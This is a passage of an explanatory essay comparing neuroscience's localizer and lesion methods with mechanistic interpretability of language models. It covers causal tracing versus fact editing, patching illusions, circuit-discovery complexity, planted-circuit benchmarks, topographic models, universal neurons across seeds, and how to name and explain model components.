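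This is a plausible reason to expect better results from networks than from the chip, although the essay offers it as a guess. Whatever a network has learned is in its weights, so a unit could be specialised for one topic. But a network performs many tasks with the same parts. If a unit serves a general operation, removing it will impair the tests that need that operation, and the unit will look specialised for those tests. This may be true of the units that Tsvilodub and colleagues selected for Theory of Mind, since some of them mattered just as much for keeping track of objects.

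### Localizing a fact and editing it

Nobody has a circuit diagram of a trained language model, but researchers can check whether different kinds of evidence agree. If a method correctly finds where a model stores a fact, that should also be the best place to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

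They located each fact by causal tracing. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a 92.3% probability as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". When the researchers add noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.1%. They then restore the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

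If the probability rises to 46.2%, the effect is 0.461/0.922 = 0.5.

Hase and colleagues changed facts mainly with ROME, which alters the output weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. They repeated this at nine layers.

At layer 6, where researchers usually make such edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

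One reason for caution is that ROME nearly always worked. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for the location of a fact to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets. They did find a connection between tracing results and editing success when they made the editing task more like tracing, by editing the model to give the correct answer to a noised prompt. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing results did.

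These results show that changing a behaviour by altering one part is weak evidence that the behaviour normally depends on that part. Similarly, someone can correct a figure in a printed report by pasting a new number over it, even if the error came from the spreadsheet behind the report. The results don't show that causal tracing is wrong about where the information is.

### A pathway that opens only during the experiment

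A possible mechanism comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They examined a version of resample ablation, also called patching, that replaces a network's activations along only one direction with their value on another input. They illustrate the problem with a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden units and then into an output $y$:

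$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and the signal travels through $h_3$. The first unit, $h_1$, has the same value, but the output does not depend on it. The second, $h_2$, could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on an input of 1 and patches in values from an input of 5. Patching $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ has the same effect. The two inputs differ along this direction only because $h_1$ differs, but the patch splits the difference equally between both units, so the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Someone looking only at the output could conclude that the network normally sends its signal through $h_1$ and $h_2$.

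Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the smallest GPT-2 model. They gave it unfinished sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then say that John gave a bottle of milk to someone. The model completes such a sentence with "Mary", the name that appears only once. An earlier study had traced how attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass information about the position of the repeated name to later heads, and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used a method called distributed alignment search to look for a direction in that MLP's neurons that would make the model prefer "John" when patched. They also searched the residual stream just after layer 8.

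The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value of 100% means that the preference disappeared on average, and a higher value means that it reversed.

| Location | Learned direction (%) | Same direction without the part that later computation ignores (%) | All activations at that location (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 46.7 | 13.5 | −8 |
| Residual stream | 140.7 | 127.5 | 123.6 |

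The MLP turns 3,072 neurons into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space can't affect anything later. Most of the effect in the MLP depended on the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, which plays the role of $h_1$. Patching all the neurons at once slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the effect persisted in both checks.

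This may explain why editing works in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that, in many layers, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on one direction. Such an edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed the search method, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard the effects as facts about how networks represent information. They also show that the test used in the table can reject a correct answer. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal. But if a researcher removes the part of its direction that the output weights ignore, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

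They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a component is still important if patching it removes nearly half of the preference.

The 1.8 figure is a good reason not to rely on that test alone. But Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, and the search found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction therefore can't show that the layer learned anything about names. They recommend searching in places that all the information has to pass through, such as the residual stream, and checking which parts of the model write to the direction and which read from it.

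### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Testing units one at a time can miss redundant units, so a complete search has to test combinations. The number of combinations doubles with each added unit. Ten units have 1,024 combinations, and 300 units have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether an algorithm could avoid such a search. One of their questions is whether a network contains a circuit of at most, say, 50 neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. Many questions of this kind are NP-hard, which means that the time every known algorithm needs in the hardest cases grows explosively with the size of the network. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can avoid this growth. The difficulty remains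 in networks with few layers, and for many of the questions even an approximate answer is hard to find.

Some more modest questions are easy to answer. Suppose a researcher puts a million units in order and removes them from the front. The network works with none removed and fails with all of them removed, so at some point removing one more unit breaks it. The researcher can find such a point in about 20 tests by removing half the units, checking whether the network still works, and continuing to halve the range. The units left just before that point form a working circuit with at least one unit that it can't do without, but the circuit may still contain many useless units.

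Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a small example to show how much the definition of a minimal circuit matters. Two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 0 or 1, and six components compute the following:

- Component 1 copies $x_2$.
- Components 2 and 3 each copy $x_1$.
- Components 4 and 5 are each 1 when the inputs differ.
- Component 6 is always 0.

The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1, which always makes it equal to $x_2$. Several circuits give this output:

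| Kind of circuit | What breaks it | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components | 2, 4 |
| Smallest possible | Removing its only component | 1 |

Removing any single component from the circuit made of components 1, 2 and 3 stops it from working, but removing 2 and 3 together leaves component 1, which works alone. The circuit made of components 2 and 4 needs both of its components, yet it shares none with the smallest working circuit, component 1.

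Hadad and colleagues also developed algorithms that find circuits in standard image models and prove that these circuits match the full model over a continuous range of inputs. Tiny changes to the input could break the match for circuits that researchers had checked only on sample inputs. The proofs require a lot of computation, but they show that strong guarantees are possible in some networks.

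NP-hardness concerns the hardest possible cases, and trained networks may be easier. Arora and colleagues, for example, used gradients to find their small circuit for verb agreement. They didn't prove that no smaller circuit exists, but researchers rarely need the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues defend the study of worst cases. They argue that experiments suggest real problems are at least as hard, since existing shortcuts often find circuits that don't match the model. This is good evidence against those shortcuts, but better ones may still work on typical networks.

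### Networks with planted circuits

In The Transmitter's *Trading places*, the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman draws on this research to argue that the complexity results point to "insurmountable" barriers, that interventions can tie a function to the wrong part of a network, and that neuroscience's tools have failed even on modestly complex circuitry. Gershman argues that machine-learning researchers who borrow these tools take on the same problems, and that neuroscientists keep using the tools largely because they have nothing better. Gershman still values the exchange between the fields because it reveals the limits of their methods.

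"Insurmountable" is too strong for results about worst cases. Researchers were also able to investigate the dormant pathways by patching a whole layer, removing part of a direction and randomising the weights, none of which is practical in a brain. Lindsay (2023) is more optimistic in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks*, because this full control makes it much easier to establish causes in an artificial network than in a brain.

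Jonas and Kording proposed testing new methods on machines that people already understand, and researchers now build artificial networks for this purpose. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes two examples. Tracr translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, and InterpBench provides more realistic transformers with known circuits.

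Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained an InterpBench-style model to use a known circuit to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. They then used several methods to score the importance of every connection between the model's parts. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above one from outside it. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing should give about 0.5.

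| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Resample ablation of each connection | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of each connection | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, with gradients from several intermediate activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 |
| Similarity between one part's output and the next part's input | 0.71 |
| Learning which connections the model can do without | 0.74 |

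The best method ranked a real connection above a false one about four times in five, so these methods can recover much of a known circuit. The differences among the better methods are less reliable because the table covers only one model and one task. Chance alone also seems able to move a result by several hundredths, since random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5.

Resample ablation did worse than guessing, although it measures each connection's effect directly and attribution patching only estimates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that changing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when several change together. On the same task in GPT-2, resample ablation found circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour slightly better than those from any other method. A method's success at reproducing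 behaviour in one model therefore doesn't guarantee that it will find the true circuit in another.

Other teams later competed on the same benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

Results are harder to interpret when nobody knows the true mechanism. In another part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues tested whether language models add two-digit numbers by carrying a 1, as people do on paper. They ran a model on 17 + 25 and replaced its activation along the suspected "carry" direction with the one from 30 + 47, which needs no carry from the units column. If the model carries a 1, it should then answer 32 instead of 42. With directions found by distributed alignment search, Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answers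 65% of the time in its best layer, and Gemma-2 2B only 35%. Either the models add in some other way or the search failed to find the right direction, whereas a low score in a model with a planted carry would clearly mean that the method had failed.

Planted circuits are probably tidier than those ordinary training produces, so a method that finds them could still fail on a normal language model. Most of these benchmarks also test only whether a method finds the right parts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* points out that researchers have rarely tested whether a method can explain what each part does, and introduces a benchmark for this based on InterpBench. For the microprocessor, a method would have to find a group of transistors and also recognise that the group adds numbers.

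## Which differences between brains and networks change what a result means?

Neuroscientists developed localizers and lesion studies for the brain, which is hard to access. Its cells fire over time, sit beside cells that respond to similar things, and belong to one particular person. A standard transformer differs in all of these respects. Some of these differences make the methods more reliable than they are in brains, while others remove checks that brain researchers depend on.

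### Access

Full access makes lesion experiments much stronger in networks than in brains. Unlike a neurologist examining a stroke patient, a researcher can compare the same network with and without the damage and record any compensation by later layers.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes artificial networks as fully observable and "(mostly) deterministic", which helps recordings less than it seems to. In a brain, noise hides small differences, so a difference that a neuroscientist can detect in a few dozen trials must be fairly large. In a network, almost every unit responds at least slightly differently to any two sentences, and does so every time, so finding a difference means very little. Its importance depends on its size relative to how much the unit varies on other inputs, and on its effect on the output.

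If neurons carry out probabilistic inference, as evidence mentioned by He et al. suggests, then some of the noise that makes the brain's responses vary between identical trials is also part of its computation. An artificial network has no such variation unless someone adds it.

Access to a system's parts doesn't by itself explain how the system works. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and the connections between them, but He and colleagues note that the map was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. Artificial networks have been similarly hard to explain, and Barrett and colleagues conclude from this that better recording tools alone won't explain the brain.

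The philosophers Kästner and Crook are more hopeful in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They think researchers should study complex AI systems much as biologists study organisms, and they expect this to go better than it has for the brain. Researchers have full access to a network and can also choose to build models that are easier to study.

Full access requires the model's weights, and He et al. point out that a model behind a company's interface may be closed to direct probing. Most experiments on language models therefore use models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and outside researchers can't check whether the findings hold for the strongest commercial models.

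### Signal

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) think the word "neuron" has misled researchers into assuming that artificial units are natural objects, like biological neurons, which are physical objects that people can measure and manipulate. They add that a single number is a poor model of the signal a biological neuron sends down its fibre, and cite a study in which it took about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one biological neuron.

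Their objection is strongest for entries of the residual stream, which a rotation can mix without changing the model's behaviour. It is weaker for MLP neurons because, as Solinsky and Pakhomov accept, nonlinearities tend to concentrate meaning in single units, though not completely. Ablation results don't depend on the analogy with cells. If removing a unit stops a model from choosing plural verbs, the unit matters for that choice.

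The differences in signal affect what it means for a unit to "respond". A cell can't fire fewer than zero times a second, so a high firing rate is a strong response and silence is no response. An entry of the residual stream can be strongly negative, and a large value of either sign can have a large effect because later layers multiply it by positive or negative weights. The language localizer ignores the sign, but a researcher who kept it would select different units.

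Time matters less in a transformer than in a brain. A brain cell's response to a picture unfolds over a fraction of a second, and the timing of its spikes may carry information. An MLP neuron takes one value for each token. Methods that analyse rhythms or spike timing can't be applied to that single value, but recording it captures the neuron's whole response to the token.

The role of a biological circuit can also change from moment to moment. He and colleagues describe circuits that perform different functions depending on which chemical signals are present. In a transformer with fixed weights, a unit's role can change only through the activations, and researchers can record all of those.

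Brain imaging differs most from recording units, because a voxel combines the signals of about a million cells. Suppose each cell had its own random preference for sentences or nonwords, with a typical size of 1. The preferences would nearly cancel, leaving an average of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}} = 0.001$$

A voxel pools the activity of many cells, so a clear preference for sentences is evidence that many of those cells share it. In a language model, each unit's activation is a single number, so its preference is evidence only about that unit, and a model with 131,072 units will have many that prefer sentences for various reasons. The same t-value is therefore weaker evidence of a specialised system in a language model than in a brain. However, recording single units avoids the problem of voxels hiding selective cells whose preferences cancel out.

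Blood flow also partly reflects how hard brain tissue is working, but a network's activations don't. This is one reason contrasts between hard and easy tasks may not carry over to language models.

### Units without neighbours

Voxels can only have clear preferences if nearby cells tend to respond alike, as they often do in the brain's outer layer. The units within a layer of a standard transformer have no neighbours. Each MLP neuron has a number, but swapping neurons 5 and 9,000, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the model's output. The order of a layer's attention heads, which each gather information from other tokens in parallel, is just as arbitrary.

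Localizers lose a useful check when they are applied to language models. Fedorenko and colleagues ignored voxels outside the patches that most of their participants shared, so a stray voxel that responded to sentences by chance didn't count. In a language model, a unit selected by chance looks the same as any other selected unit. Researchers can partly make up for this by running the localizer on two separate sets of sentences and keeping the units that both runs select.

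"Region" also means something different in a network. In a brain, a region is usually a continuous piece of tissue whose cells share connections and respond to similar things. The "language network" that AlKhamissi and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B is a list of units with high t-values. Those units need not exchange information with each other, and the list has no natural boundary, since the researchers could have taken the top 2% instead of the top 1%.

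Other definitions use the model's structure, so a region could be a layer, an attention head, or a group of neurons that repeatedly affect the same predictions. Depth is the closest thing a transformer has to anatomy. When Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons between copies of GPT-2, the best matches tended to be at similar depths, so neurons in early and late layers seem to have different functions.

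The lack of anatomy makes ablation more precise in networks. A stroke or surgery also damages tissue around the area of interest, whereas a researcher can remove 163 units scattered over 32 blocks and leave everything between them intact.

### Giving a model a map

In topographic models, the designers assign each unit a fixed position on a flat sheet and penalise the model during training when nearby units respond differently. The idea comes from the brain, where long connections take up space and energy. In a computer, a connection between two distant units on the sheet takes no more memory or computation than any other.

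In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) built a topographic model called Topo-Omni from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which accepts video, sound and text. After every layer, they inserted one weight matrix that maps the activations onto a rectangular grid of units and another that maps them back. They joined the grids into one sheet, with vision and hearing side by side and the language module above them.

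The training compares two numbers for each pair of units in a small area. One is the correlation $r_{ij}$ between the activations of units $i$ and $j$ over many video clips. The other is how close together they are:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{distance}}$$

The penalty depends on how well these two lists of numbers agree:

$$L_{\text{spatial}} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \text{corr}\big(\{r_{ij}\}, \{d_{ij}\}\big)\Big)$$

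Suppose three units A, B and C lie in a row, with A and B at a distance of 1, B and C at 2, and A and C at 3. The closeness values for these pairs, in the same order, are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25. If the pairs' activations correlate at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the penalty is about 0.001. If the correlations are instead 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, so that the most distant pair has the most similar activations, the penalty is 0.97.

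Training on this penalty alone would ruin the model, because the penalty doesn't reward doing anything useful. The researchers therefore also trained Topo-Omni to reproduce captions that the original model had written for 4,364 videos.

They then ran three localizers from brain research on the language module, using text as input:

| Network | Target and control | Selected units | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
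| Language | Sentences and nonwords | 622 | 1.39 |
| Multiple demand | Multi-step arithmetic and questions about stories | 586 | 0.54 |
| Theory of Mind | False beliefs and false photographs | 598 | 0.15 |

If the responses follow bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would sort about 76% of items correctly for language, 61% for multiple demand and 53% for Theory of Mind. Guessing would sort 50% correctly, so the preference is clear for language but barely present for Theory of Mind.

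All three effects are highly significant in the paper (p < 0.001), but p-values are a poor guide to the size of an effect. The test also treats the 598 Theory of Mind units as independent, although training made neighbouring units respond alike. The multiple-demand contrast compares arithmetic with stories, so the units could be responding to numbers rather than to difficulty.

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues tested the effects of changing units only for visual categories. When they suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision part of the model, it almost completely stopped identifying faces but could still identify most bodies, scenes and objects. When they pushed 15% of the face units towards their usual response to faces, the model reported a face for nearly every picture. The suppression subtracted the average difference between faces and other pictures, so it may have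 actively pushed the model away from answering "face", which a lesion does not do. Nobody has yet shown that the model's language cluster is necessary for language.

The map seems to make little difference to what the model can do. A version with the same training but no spatial penalty scored 43.7% on a test that combines pictures, sound and text, compared with 43.8% for Topo-Omni. The two versions also predicted human brain responses about equally well in 11 of 12 visual regions, and their selected visual units had similar response profiles. So the penalty grouped units with similar responses together, but their selectivity didn't depend on it.

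A cluster in Topo-Omni is therefore weak evidence that an ability needs its own region, since the training rewards clusters. The layout is also partly the designers' choice. They put vision in one part of the sheet and searched only that part for visual regions. Without this restriction, units selective for visual categories also appeared in the language module.

A map is more useful for imitating brain experiments that are imprecise in space. Magnetic stimulation, for example, affects a whole patch of brain tissue, and researchers can only simulate that in a model where units have neighbours. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues also used the model to find new contrasts to try in people. They looked for groups of video clips that activate distinct sets of units, and found one group showing animals and another showing natural landscapes. In scans of 83 people, both contrasts produced responses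 in the right prefrontal cortex. This result comes from one dataset, and nobody has tested whether those areas are needed for anything.

### What is a second subject?

Brain researchers scan many people because a finding in one brain may not hold in another. Testing Llama-3-8B on the 240 sentences in the language localizer helps show how that model responds to sentences in general, but not how other models respond. For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models tested, and some of the ten that AlKhamissi and colleagues lesioned came from the same family.

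In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) defines an individual, or "model instance", by its design, initial weights and training data. The smallest change is a new random seed, which changes the initial weights but not the design or training data. A model from another company may differ in all three. A checkpoint, a saved copy from partway through training, is more like the same person at a younger age. Comparing checkpoints can show whether a unit's role is stable during training, but not whether other individuals have such a unit.

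Single units mostly don't recur, even between seeds. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the MLP neurons of five GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other models whose activations correlated with it most strongly. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will match fairly well by chance, so they repeated the search among random mixtures of neurons and subtracted the result:

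$$\text{excess correlation} = \text{average over models}\,(\text{best match} - \text{best match among mixtures})$$

A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified. The share was similar in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and 4.2% in the small GPT-2. These neurons tended to activate rarely but strongly, and usually had a clear interpretation, such as responding to medical text or to a comma just before the current token.

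The threshold is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and it matters a lot. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used a slightly different version of the measure on five small GPT-2 models at three points in training:

| Threshold | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
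| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Nandan and colleagues found that more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, so universal neurons are fairly stable. They also report that ablating all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, the ablation result would mean that the model barely needs about 95% of its MLP neurons. That is hard to believe, so the persistence figures are the safer result.

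Networks trained from different seeds may develop parts that do the same thing in different places. Trott studied attention heads that direct much of their attention to the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes with nine seeds each. In every size, such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their location varied much more than their timing. In the smallest model, they were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

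Trott reports an average correlation of 0.99 between the growth curves of same-size models trained from different random seeds, and 0.95 between those of models of different sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The curves also start rising at similar times, which is better evidence. Trott measured where the heads direct their attention but did not test whether the models need them.

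Larger patterns can recur as well. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares maps of how sensitive a model's attention heads are to different kinds of token, and finds very similar overall structure in four seeds. The researchers don't know why some details differ, and they examined only one seed closely.

These results favour rerunning a localizer on each new model, as Fedorenko and colleagues did with each person, and comparing what the selected units do rather than which units they are. Trott suggests other comparisons, including when a component develops in training and how it interacts with other components.

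Researchers who study networks have an advantage in that they can train many individual networks on exactly the same text. But this is expensive for large models, and Trott notes that developers rarely release more than one seed. Existing models are also a poor sample of possible models, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes.

### Names from psychology

Brain researchers named the Theory of Mind network after an ability that psychologists had already studied in people. When researchers give the same name to units in a language model, they suggest that the model has this ability and that these units serve it, but a localizer alone does not support either claim.

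*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) warns against inferring an underlying capacity from a behaviour. A network that separates photographs of animals from other photographs may have learned what animals have in common, or it may rely on backgrounds that happen to appear with animals in its training data. Similarly, a model could pass a false-belief test by reasoning about what a character believes or by some simpler method. This problem arises in practice, as with the Theory of Mind units that proved just as important for tracking objects.

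In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, the philosophers Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes an internal signal represent one thing rather than another. A signal that is active for every cat might represent cats or cat-shaped things. They recommend distinguishing two senses of "feature": the part of the network that carries the information, and what the information is about. A localizer can help find the part that carries the information, but establishing what the information is about takes other evidence.

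Trott prefers to start with components whose definitions don't come from human concepts, such as induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps predict whatever followed it last time. This definition mentions only tokens, and a network trained to predict tokens would clearly benefit from such a head. Solinsky and Pakhomov similarly define the meaning of a sparse autoencoder feature by which prompts activate it and how it changes the output.

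The psychological names are also worth keeping because they lead to predictions that can fail, as the Theory of Mind label's did when Jamaa and colleagues compared those units with arithmetic units. The test was possible only because the name, unlike one such as "set 7", had implications beyond the twenty stories used to select the units.

Kästner and Crook argue that if people lack the right concepts for what a network does, they can invent new ones, as scientists regularly do. They also see little reason to think that networks contain structures too alien for people to grasp. This supports starting with human concepts, as long as researchers are willing to replace them.

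A reasonable compromise is to name units after the contrast that selected them, such as "false-belief units". They could be named after the ability itself if removing them impaired performance on many different tests of it but not on tests of the likely shortcuts. By this standard, no units can yet be called Theory of Mind units. The name "formal reasoning neurons" fits the ones Han and colleagues found fairly well, but many of their language neurons might be better called "agreement neurons".

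### When does finding a part explain an ability?

He and colleagues organise the subject using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. For a cash register, the computational level is what it does, which is add prices. The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, such as adding the last digits first and carrying a 1. The implementation level is the gears or silicon circuits that carry out the procedure.

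For verb agreement, the computational description is that the model produces grammatical sentences. An algorithmic description might be that it finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and chooses the verb to match. An implementation-level finding would be that certain units represent the subject's number. Localizers and ablations mostly produce implementation-level findings, and He et al. think researchers have neglected the computational level in particular.

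That level is harder to describe than it seems, because a network may not do what its developers trained it to do. Many image classifiers trained on labelled photographs of objects rely more on texture, while people rely more on shape. A researcher who assumes that such a network recognises objects as people do may design the wrong contrast. He and colleagues also suspect that the algorithm and its implementation are harder to separate in artificial networks, whose units are much simpler than cells.

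Vilas and colleagues argue that researchers often find a part that affects a behaviour and call it the mechanism, when a mechanistic explanation should describe the parts, what each one does, and how they work together to produce the behaviour. Neuroscientists similarly knew for a long time which circuits were involved in processing speech, but understood the role of each one better only after working out what steps the task might require. Vilas and colleagues suggest that causal tracing may have failed to predict where to edit a fact because researchers had found an important location without establishing what happens there.

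They also ask researchers to use severe tests, meaning tests that a wrong explanation would probably fail. Before accepting a result, a researcher should ask how likely the method was to show that the proposed mechanism was absent if it really was. The sentences-versus-nonwords localizer is a weak test when used alone, because it selects the top 1% of units in any model.

Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues went beyond localization in InceptionV1, an image classifier. After finding neurons that respond to curves, the researchers traced the connections back to the input and found that simple edge detectors feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. This circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the same plan, and its responses to the same images closely resembled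 those of the original neurons.

Rebuilding a circuit in this way is a severe test, because a plan missing an essential step would probably not have worked. Neuroscientists can't do this with living tissue. But curves are a simple feature that researchers can define precisely, and nobody has written a comparable plan for understanding a false belief.

Philosophers disagree about whether a network has a single correct set of parts. Vilas and colleagues want researchers to choose parts that match the basic steps of a well-supported theory. Williams and colleagues question whether there is one true way to divide a network. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level, and researchers might likewise use neurons for one purpose and subspaces for another. On this view, a larger autoencoder that splits one "dog" feature into several hasn't necessarily failed.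 Williams and colleagues still consider some divisions better than others, judging each by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding.

Neuroscientists have long been divided over how to explain an ability. In 2021, David Barack and John Krakauer distinguished two views, which they named after the scientists Charles Sherrington and John Hopfield. On the Sherringtonian view, specific neurons, connected in circuits, carry out the computations behind the ability. On the Hopfieldian view, the explanation lies in the states of a whole population of neurons and the space those states occupy. Much of neuroscience has moved towards the second view, according to He and colleagues.

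In a Sherringtonian account of verb agreement, certain neurons would detect a plural subject and act through their connections on the neurons that promote "are". In a Hopfieldian account, plural subjects would move the model's activations into one part of activation space and singular subjects into another, and later layers would produce the verb based on that position. Ablating single units suits the first account, while probes, steering and the search for subspaces suit the second.

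Comparisons of networks trained from different seeds give some support to the Hopfieldian view for claims about models in general. Few single neurons recur between seeds, but Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which the networks had overlapping subspaces even though their individual neurons differed. Induction heads are a counterexample, since they are parts of a circuit and researchers have found them in models of many sizes. The kind of explanation that carries over to other models may therefore depend on the ability being explained.
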